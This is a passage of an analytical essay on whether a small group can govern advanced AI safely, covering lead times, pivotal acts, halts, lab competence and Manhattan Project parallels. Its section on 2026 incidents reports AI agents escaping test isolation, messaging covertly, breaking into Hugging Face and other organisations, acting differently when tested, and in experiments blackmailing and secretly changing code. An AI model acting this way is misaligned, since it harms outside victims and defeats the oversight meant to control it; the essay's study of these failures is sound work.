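He still saw some value in careful companies. He believed that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he thought a year's delay was worth having even if disaster followed. An unexpected breakthrough in alignment would also need a project able to use it. That project would have to start keeping its work secret early, because if it waited until AGI was obviously close, its rivals would already have almost everything they needed.

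### How many months are missing

Nobody knows how long the safety work would take once dangerous systems are within reach. If it takes 12 to 24 months, which is within the one to three years envisaged in Greenblatt's plan for government action, a four-month lead would be 8 to 20 months too short.

| Lead over followers | Missing if the work takes 12 months | Missing if it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
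| None (stolen weights) | 12 | 24 |
| 4 months | 8 | 20 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 |

A company cannot make its rivals wait through its own skill, so the additional time needed has to come from the rivals' consent or from enforcement.

The table overstates the leading company's advantage because it counts only the lead over open-weight developers. The four American models on Epoch's list span about four points. If eight points correspond to about four months, as in Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, the leading company is only about two months ahead of the fourth. It would need its American rivals' consent even to use the full four-month lead over open-weight developers.

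Followers might slow down if a leader stopped selling access to its best model, because they would have nothing new to distil. The measured lags come from a period when the leaders were selling access to most of their models, so a leader that kept its best system secret and secure might stay ahead for rather more than four months.

### Making a short lead go further

One reply to Yudkowsky is that if the leader's AI systems make safety research three to six times faster, four months would be enough for work that would otherwise take 12 to 24 months.

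Holden Karnofsky defends this general approach in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, which recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. He thinks working on these four is about as much of a plan as anyone needs for now. He concedes that helping careful projects succeed is highly controversial, and that many people worried about extinction assume it does more harm than good.

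In his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that no single act has to decide the outcome. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, and take up the opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise use to grow quickly. Each would lower the risk a little, and none would require a company to overpower the rest of the world.

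Greenblatt's plan for a leading company acting alone also relies on AI labour. The company uses its lead of two to nine months to reach the point where it can hand the safety work over to AI systems, and he accepts that the handover may be "janky". He thinks a longer lead would require political will.

None of this works unless there is a period when AI systems can do serious alignment research but are not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky expects no such period, because he thinks a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to help much. Even if he is wrong, people would have to check the systems' research, and four months is a short time to check two years of work. Rivals would also be using AI to speed up their own research.

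AISI describes the lead as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. But a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### A single decisive act

If a short lead is not enough, the leading project could try to stop the race by force. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the first project with an aligned AGI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. His example was destroying every graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most AI models. He used the example to show roughly how powerful the AGI would have to be, not to recommend the act, and he argued that nothing much weaker would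 work.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that same year to projects even intending such an act. He argued that a company planning to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives its rivals and their governments good reason to distrust it and race against it. It also has to recruit people who are comfortable imposing their will on the world, and they may not be the people one would want in charge of an AGI. Critch preferred that AI developers supply evidence and tools, while governments and other institutions do the regulating.

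Christiano objected that a company strong enough to take away the world's chips could dictate almost anything else too, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence that ordinary politics would fail.

A decisive act would make premise 1 true by force, since the few would stay in control for as long as they liked. But states that saw it coming would try to prevent it. Four companies are within a few months of one another, so one of them probably could not prepare such an act without the others, or their governments, finding out.

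### Chips, and an international halt

Governments already have a less drastic means of enforcement. Because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, a few governments could restrict the supply to everyone else. Epoch thinks export controls may well widen the American lead in the near term. But Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Controls are also much better at slowing the training of new models than at stopping people from running models they have already downloaded.

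In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go much further and call for an international halt. They want powerful AI chips gathered in places where inspectors from several countries can monitor them, and suggest that nobody be allowed more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without such supervision. They would also stop research into more efficient AI methods. In 2021 Yudkowsky had been sceptical of stirring up public fear. He thought it might buy a few months, or lead officials to decide that their own country must build AGI first. By 2025 his technical argument had changed little, but he was writing for the general public and asking for the kind of coordination he had earlier ruled out.

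*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* supports a halt because a halt depends on fewer things going right. The essay counts eight conditions that must all be met for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. It prefers "Off Switch and Halt", one of four scenarios that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe. But a plan with fewer conditions is not always more likely to succeed. A plan that needs eight independent conditions, each 80% likely, has a 17% chance of success, which is better than a plan that needs one condition that is 5% likely.

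Competent heads of government might well be able to start a halt in advanced AI development without a competent society behind them. The frontier developers and their closest followers are mostly in two countries, and the essential chip suppliers are in a few more, so a handful of leaders could agree on the main terms. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a limited number of very large data centres.

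Maintaining the halt would be harder. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips when the treaty begins and the requirement falls threefold each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. If it falls twentyfold a year, about a dozen would be enough, and inspectors would have to look for them in offices and spare rooms. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the research as well as count the chips. A real halt would itself slow the decline, since much of the recent progress depended on large experiments and on copying frontier models. Even so, the treaty would come to rely on customs officers, police forces and university departments in many countries. Cheaters might also spread covert training across many sites, and MIRI's governance researchers have studied whether this could undermine such restrictions.

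Heads of government also leave office. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and an agreement between leaders alone lasts only as long as their successors want it to. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought that only a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and some trust from the other could make such a deal, much as only Nixon could open relations with China. The public would not need to understand alignment for the deal to work, but enough voters would have to keep accepting the halt, election after election, while being told that it was costing them money.

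## Whether the people in charge of advanced AI are competent enough

AI companies employ some of the most gifted engineers in the world, but premise 2 also requires decision-makers to recognise the danger, know what to do about it, and run their operations well enough that ordinary mistakes don't ruin the result. By late 2026 many of them clearly recognised the danger. There is much less evidence that they know what to do about it, or that their daily work is careful enough.

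### What an adequate project would look like

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would need. Yudkowsky had been complaining that no existing project deserved the help of someone who cared about the common good. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, answered with six requirements:

- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control of the AI can be trusted with it.
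- Closure: the project can keep its research within a trusted group.
- Operational security: spies and thieves cannot take the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- Common-good commitment: leaders and staff are credibly committed to everyone's welfare, now and in the long run.
- Alignment mindset: someone with technical control can invent new and deep alignment measures, and everyone else expects alignment to be very hard and very dangerous.
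- Resources: the project has enough computing power, talent and private knowledge to stay more than a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

He described several levels for each requirement, starting with "token", but said he mostly thinks in terms of adequate and not adequate. Token security means that random people cannot wander through the building. Adequate security means that a major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort. It would also require every project member to pass screening like that for a government security clearance, and the AGI to run in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks.

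Command is at the token level when power does not lie with people who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI. At the adequate level, every board member understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not even object if the technical leaders prepared a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.

A project has a token alignment mindset if some of its leaders vaguely understand that an AI will not automatically do what the boss wants, and have hired people who at least pretend to work on the problem. An adequate project treats alignment as most of the work of building an AGI. Its technical lead has already invented deep alignment measures and has almost unlimited authority to do the work.

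Yudkowsky set such a high standard for closure and security because he expected the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely. During that time, a thief could remove the safeguards from the code. Someone who expects a less abrupt transition could accept a lower standard.

### Why competence is hard to pool or to recognise

Yudkowsky argued that when a strong project merges with a weaker one, the result is only as strong as the weaker one. If one company screens all its employees and another only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged company will have unscreened employees. This weakest-link rule presumably doesn't apply to resources, since two companies' chips and researchers add up. A merger meant to lengthen a lead could therefore gain months but make the code easier to steal.

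Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest requirement because people who lack it cannot recognise it in others. The programmer and investor Paul Graham had similarly argued that a manager with no taste in design cannot tell which designers are worth hiring. Yudkowsky argued that people with only ordinary caution cannot tell who thinks more deeply than they do, and that people who see no danger at all cannot tell useful paranoia from an executive's empty statement about safety. He concluded that when someone persuades another government or rich company to start an AGI project, it will lack the mindset unless something extraordinary happens. In 2017 he believed that avoiding this would essentially mean trusting him, Nate Soares or possibly Paul Christiano.

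That standard is hard for others to use, because people who lack the mindset can check Yudkowsky's claim to have it only by his results. By 2022 he and Soares felt that their own alignment research had failed, according to their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, in *Living in an Inadequate World*, that picking the right expert in a dispute is much easier than being one. Perhaps both are true in different fields. People can choose between bridge engineers by seeing whose bridges stand, but they can't yet judge alignment researchers that way because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

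In 2017 Yudkowsky judged that no AI project was adequate. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate to become adequate in resources, but that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had made any progress on alignment mindset. When Yudkowsky published *Six Dimensions* in 2022, Bensinger commented that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. He also doubted that an adequate project could exist without his knowing about it.

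Other people in that discussion questioned the list. CronoDAS argued that secrecy leads to groupthink, since every additional person who understands a project could warn those running it against doing something stupid. Secrecy may therefore reduce the competence it is supposed to protect. Ofer pointed out that even perfect secrecy and security would not stop researchers from leaving and taking what they had learned to a rival or a company of their own.

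Mitchell Porter made the more basic objection that the pivotal act expected of such a project amounted to taking over the world before anyone had worked out how to use that much power well. Bensinger replied that the act would give humanity time to work that out. His reply relies heavily on the project's commitment to the common good, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Some of the requirements are more practical than they look. The commenter lc suggested a way to test how well a company keeps secrets: offer an employee a bonus for getting restricted information out of another team. The other team passes if it reports the suspicious questions. lc argued that companies could get better at this kind of discretion if they wanted to, since governments have taught it passably for decades.

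### The incidents of 2026

Yudkowsky's security requirement is about keeping thieves out, but in the most striking failures of 2026, AI systems under test broke into other people's computers.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, for instance by writing and running programs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the attack in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

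OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop either the messages or the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It made its first public statement the next day, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

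Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe a longer run of failures. By their account, agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, and large numbers were active on the internet in June. They add that the August reviews showed the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a halt to this research, so they are likely to put the case harshly. But if their dates are right, agents had been escaping for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had either not noticed or not done enough about it.

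On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Outside firms had supplied the test environments, and some were set up wrongly, so the models could reach the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for the tests. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds that Anthropic later found it was struggling to check new test environments as fast as they were created, and that it froze and rebuilt part of that system.

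Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a critical but fairly sympathetic blog post, thezvi passes on a complaint about the company's letter to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence that the models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. A misconfigured test explains how the models could reach real computers, but not why they attacked them. The reason may be innocent, since a model that expects to attack practice targets could mistake a real system for one. Distinguishing such a mistake from misaligned goals would take a close study of what the models did, which is a reason not to give Congress a confident answer early.

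UK AISI had a similar failure in its own cyber tests, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's staff specialise in testing dangerous systems, so these failures happen to experts as well as to commercial companies in a hurry. A developer therefore cannot become safe just by handing its tests to a competent outsider.

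Most of these mistakes seem to have been preventable without solving a deep scientific problem. The companies already knew enough to check what a test computer was connected to and to notice when hundreds of supposedly separate agents were communicating. That makes the mistakes easier to fix than misalignment itself, but it also counts against the people who made them.

### Evidence that the companies do some things well

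The same companies also look for faults in their own models and often find them. One method is to study "model organisms", which are AI models created with a known fault. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers can use them to learn how easily a kind of misalignment appears and whether a proposed remedy works. Anthropic has also built automated tools that search its models for deception and other bad behaviour. In controlled experiments, its researchers have found leading models engaging in simulated blackmail and secretly changing code. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to look for this behaviour or publish it.

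Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions more closely, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also says that alignment has improved on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes. The post's graphs show the writer's impressions rather than data.

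Anthropic has also invited outsiders to check its work. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR also reviewed a later risk report, and questioned its method but agreed that the risk was low. The incidents do not contradict these judgements, because breaking into a few companies is far from a catastrophe. But outside reviewers see only what a company shows them, and *The perilous state of frontier AI* points out that the public depends even more on what the companies choose to disclose.

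The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in AI development, grades the leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts score each company in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. None scored above a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

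These grades are the opinions of a small panel, and they depend on how much a company publishes as well as how careful it is. The panel also could not inspect the companies' test systems, where the failures of 2026 occurred. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grades but later had the most prominent incidents. They may test and disclose more than companies with worse grades, in which case a lack of reported incidents at those companies would not show that they are safer.

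### Whether anyone has a plan for superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead.

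The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He did not doubt the company's effort, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. In a clarification, he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors, a process he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both statements.

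The extinction figure is one person's estimate, and others could reasonably reject it. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence because it concerns his own field at his own company, and he had nothing obvious to gain by making his employer look unprepared. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, made a similar assessment in a personal capacity. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also says that concern about extinction increases with seniority. If he is right, ignorance of the danger is not the main problem at the top.

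One could reply that no plan is complete before the research is done, and that NASA did not know how to land on the Moon when it started the Apollo programme. Hubinger had earlier argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that aligning AI might be about as difficult as Apollo, and that little evidence so far ruled this out. But NASA could test its rockets without endangering everyone and could postpone a launch. An AI company might not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence, and it can't postpone for long with rivals only months behind.

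*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company means to build the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then go on to superintelligence. CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed but concedes that it is one of the few fully laid-out plans anyone has. The strategy also leaves its central step open, because the company hopes to discover the alignment method along the way, probably with a great deal of help from its own models. Premise 2 allows for people who are not yet competent but can become so. Anthropic has the joint best grade in the Safety Index, but the person leading its research does not yet see that the people there will become competent.

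### Government experts and their powers

If company staff are not competent enough, government experts might catch what they miss. To do that, governments need skilled people, access to the models, and the power to act on what they find. The institutions that exist in 2026 each have some of these, but none is strong in all three.

UK AISI probably has the strongest technical team. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and it has more than 100 technical staff. Developers voluntarily let it test some of their models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model or block its release.

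CAISI, the American counterpart, also depends on voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can tell other officials that a model is dangerous, but it cannot itself block the model's release.

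The EU AI Office has much greater legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are new, and because they apply mainly to what companies sell in Europe, they may do little about a dangerous system that an American company uses only internally.

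All three are tiny next to the companies. The complaints listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, several thousand times what Britain gave its taskforce. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the institutes don't need equal budgets. But they have to compete with the companies for staff and keep up with more models and longer tests each year.

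Government experts may also be much better at some tasks than others. In the discussion of *Six Dimensions*, lc doubted that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, could run a good AI research project. Its managers can tell whether an employee has found a way into a router, but they could not so easily tell whether an AI researcher had made a breakthrough or was bluffing. The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, whose staff are specialists. But hacking tests have clear results, and nobody yet knows how to check a claim that a superintelligence is aligned, so AISI could not do this for a minister who asked.

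### Incompetence, or a system that catches its errors?

Defenders of the companies can point out that people found the faults of 2026, investigated them and published the results. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work afterwards. Aviation became safe partly because airlines and investigators learn from accidents and near misses, and an airline that reports many near misses may be safer than one that reports none. The number of incidents doesn't show whether a company is competent. Better signs are who noticed each fault, how long that took, and whether it happened again.

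The record on those questions is poor. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The public learned of some of Anthropic's incidents up to three months after they happened. And if Yudkowsky and colleagues are right about May and June, OpenAI did not respond to its agents' earlier escapes with changes that prevented the July attack. The reviews were better than the monitoring, because they were detailed, involved outsiders and criticized the companies.

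Some optimists think this is good enough, because developers can fail many times, learn from each failure and still end up with safe systems. That works as long as every failure is survivable. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 20 serious incidents a year and an independent 90% chance of stopping each one in time. Its chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With the models of 2026, the two or so it missed would be embarrassing and expensive. If one of them could do irreparable harm, the company would have to do far better, since even a 99% success rate would leave an 18% chance of missing at least one.

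Learning from failures also becomes harder if models behave differently when they detect a test. Coxon said after he resigned that models now recognise tests and take them into account in their answers, and that he routinely saw this in his work. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and a developer might discover some faults only after giving the model real authority.

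The incidents are therefore compatible with a moderately competent industry that can correct its mistakes while its systems are still weak. They don't support the stronger claim that the same people could handle a system that must work the first time. For that claim to be credible, a company would have to notice its own failures within hours, before its victims did, and go a long time without repeating them. It would also need the plan that Hubinger says Anthropic does not have.

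## The Manhattan Project: scientists who built the bomb but did not control it

People who recognise a danger and know what to do about it may still answer to someone who disagrees. Premise 3 says that the few can act on their judgement anyway. The best-documented test of this premise is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some of its scientists foresaw the nuclear arms race before the war ended. They tried several times to prevent it but failed.

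Building the bomb, keeping it secret and deciding how to use it were separate tasks, and the Manhattan Project's scientists did much better at the first than at the other two. Some people cite the project as proof that a few brilliant minds are enough, and others as proof that experts are powerless, but they are mostly talking about different tasks.

### A few people at the turning points

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, and each of those did the same to another atom, the number of reactions would double at every step, and together they would release enormous energy. Szilard did not know of an atom that behaved this way. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, and Szilard realised that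 uranium might be the material he needed.

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Britain, estimated that a bomb would take only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A French estimate the year before was at least 13 tons. Their memorandum prompted a British study, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The British sent the study to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, head of the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He won over the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, and by late 1942 the United States had a full bomb programme.

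In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) lists 16 people who each seem to have changed the course of events. He thinks some of them may have moved the date of the first bomb by a year or more. He admits that such a list favours people whose actions happened to have large effects.

The historian Alex Wellerstein gives less credit to individuals. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed in 1939, probably did not affect when the Americans built the bomb. The letter led to Briggs's committee, which did little. But Wellerstein does credit Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. He thinks only Bush had both the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a production programme.

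### What it took to build the bomb

In June 1944 the project's contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in every 1,100 Americans. Many workers soon left because conditions were bad, so around 500,000 people worked on the project in total. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists, or at most 2%.

Spending was just as lopsided. The American programme cost $1.83 billion through August 1945, roughly nine days of the country's war spending. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, took 60% of the money. The Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium (the other bomb material), took 20%. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's team designed the bombs, took 4%, as did other research.

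General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, headed the whole project. Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, argues that Groves deserves the credit for the bomb and promoted Oppenheimer as its inventor for propaganda. The official history, which the government published within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, celebrated the nuclear physicists, although engineers and chemists outnumbered them. Anker also notes that Roger Williams, a senior chemist at the industrial contractor DuPont, earned $26,400 a year while Oppenheimer earned $10,000. Salaries are weak evidence, since large companies usually pay better than laboratories. The division of the budget is stronger evidence for Anker's view of the physicists.

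Even if Groves gets credit, only a very small number of people were in charge. Most workers did not need to understand nuclear weapons, and many did not know they were making one. Their job was to build plants and run machines, which American industry already knew how to do. The project is therefore good evidence that a few people can direct an enormous task that almost nobody else understands, if a rich state and competent companies carry out their orders.

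Britain lacked that support. Its physicists were ahead of the Americans in 1941, but they concluded that building a bomb was too big a job for Britain in wartime, and many of them later worked on the American bomb.

Working in small, isolated teams also made simple mistakes hard to correct. British and German physicists both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and gave up on using it in reactors. The Americans told the British about the error, but nobody told the Germans, who relied instead on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. For two years the Americans overlooked the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs, until the British pointed it out.

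### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A handful of scientists once had to judge whether their work might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were leading a study of fusion bombs, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a second, much larger reaction. Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would produce heat never before seen on Earth, and he worried that this heat might start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea.

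Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere. After more calculations, Teller and the rest of the group concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. The danger had appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, and it did not ignite the atmosphere.

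The German programme seems to have handled a similar worry less carefully. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run out of control, but never got a final answer. Hitler sometimes joked that the scientists might set the globe on fire.

This may be the strongest example in favour of relying on a competent few. The scientists noticed a danger to the whole world, investigated it and got the right answer without any help from the public. But Ord doubts that they were careful enough. Outsiders could not check the secret calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954 American weapons scientists calculated that a fusion bomb called Castle Bravo would have the force of 5 million tons of TNT. Although they had more time and better knowledge than Teller's group, they wrongly assumed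 that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected.

Even a small chance of error matters when the stakes are this high. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1942 calculation had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that a mistake would have left a 1% chance of igniting the air. The overall risk would have been 1 in 10,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is 230,000 expected deaths, more than the 200,000 deaths over five years that Ord attributes to the Hiroshima bombing. Ord suggests that a separate team should have repeated the work from scratch and another should have argued against going ahead. Both teams could have worked in secret.

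The episode provides little evidence about whether experts can overrule their superiors, because the calculation gave the answer everyone wanted. If Teller had been right that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, somebody would have had to persuade Groves and Roosevelt to abandon it in wartime, and a German test could still have destroyed the world.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard had worried about secrecy from the start. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. In 2015 MIRI published Katja Grace's study of his efforts, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had separately vetted them. It is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but Grace judged that it did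 neither.

His second attempt came in early 1939, once physicists everywhere had heard about fission. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split uranium atom released more than one neutron on average, so Szilard asked the people who might measure this not to publish. In March he and Teller met Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had recently moved to New York. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he accepted the majority's decision. According to Wellerstein, Szilard also persuaded physicists in Britain and Denmark.

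Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, refused, and on 22 April his team published a measurement of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. In *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Plokhy describes the effect in Germany, where Paul Harteck, a physicist in Hamburg, told the military authorities that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. On 29 April, German physicists met under the Ministry of Education and founded the Uranium Club to coordinate their research. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

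It was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, since one refusal was enough to break the silence everyone else had kept. Yet the silence might not have lasted long anyway. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of learning about fission. The Soviet Union's first uranium project was instead prompted by a newspaper article. In May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article on uranium research, and a historian at Yale posted it to his father, a leading Soviet geochemist, who began lobbying for a programme.

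Grace thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. For example, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked. Publishing it might have corrected the Germans' mistake about graphite, but Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

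### Military secrecy and the Soviet spies

Once the government took over, secrecy no longer depended on physicists agreeing with one another. Wellerstein thinks this shift was the most important legacy of Szilard's campaign, because the physicists' informal system for screening papers gradually became official censorship. The government hid the project from the public until the bomb fell on Hiroshima, and German and Japanese spies apparently learned little about it.

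Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages of material, by one Soviet estimate. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and the American physicist Theodore Hall both gave the Soviets detailed designs. Historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. The secrecy was also a clue, because in 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names were disappearing from the journals and guessed why.

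Neither a voluntary agreement nor an army could keep the secret of the bomb from a determined state. Groves enforced military secrecy by allowing each person to know only what their job required, so few of those working on the bomb knew enough to discuss what it would do to the world.

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1941 Roosevelt kept decisions about using the bomb for himself and five advisers: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Vannevar Bush, and Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant. Bush told the other scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Toby Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the subject came from scientists, while the politicians had spent little time on it.

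The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the best chance of getting round this rule. Among scientists, only Einstein was more famous. In 1944 Bohr argued that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and propose joint control, in the hope of preventing an arms race. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, excerpted in Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb* (2017), he wrote that the Allies should raise the matter openly because no country could be sure the others were sincere until they had all discussed what each would concede.

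Winston Churchill angrily rejected the idea of approaching the Soviets when Bohr came to see him in London. Roosevelt was much friendlier. He told Bohr that he agreed with the idea and that Churchill would probably come round. But a month later, in September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. CERN Courier reports that Einstein then suggested contacting leading scientists in other countries directly, but Bohr refused to break wartime security rules.

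Soviet spies had already obtained most of what Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets, so in hindsight his plan would have given up little. Ord is still unsure whether it would have prevented the Cold War, or whether it was wise given what people knew at the time. Bohr had a good argument, great prestige and a private meeting with the president, who apparently agreed with him, but he still failed to get his plan adopted.

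### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, Szilard's main aim was to stop the United States from bombing Japan. He feared the bombing would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. He got an appointment at the White House, but the new president, Harry Truman, sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard proposed that a group of scientists should advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. Szilard remembered Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

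In June a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, produced the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. It called for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on Japan. The four scientists on the government's advisory panel, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, rejected the proposal, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

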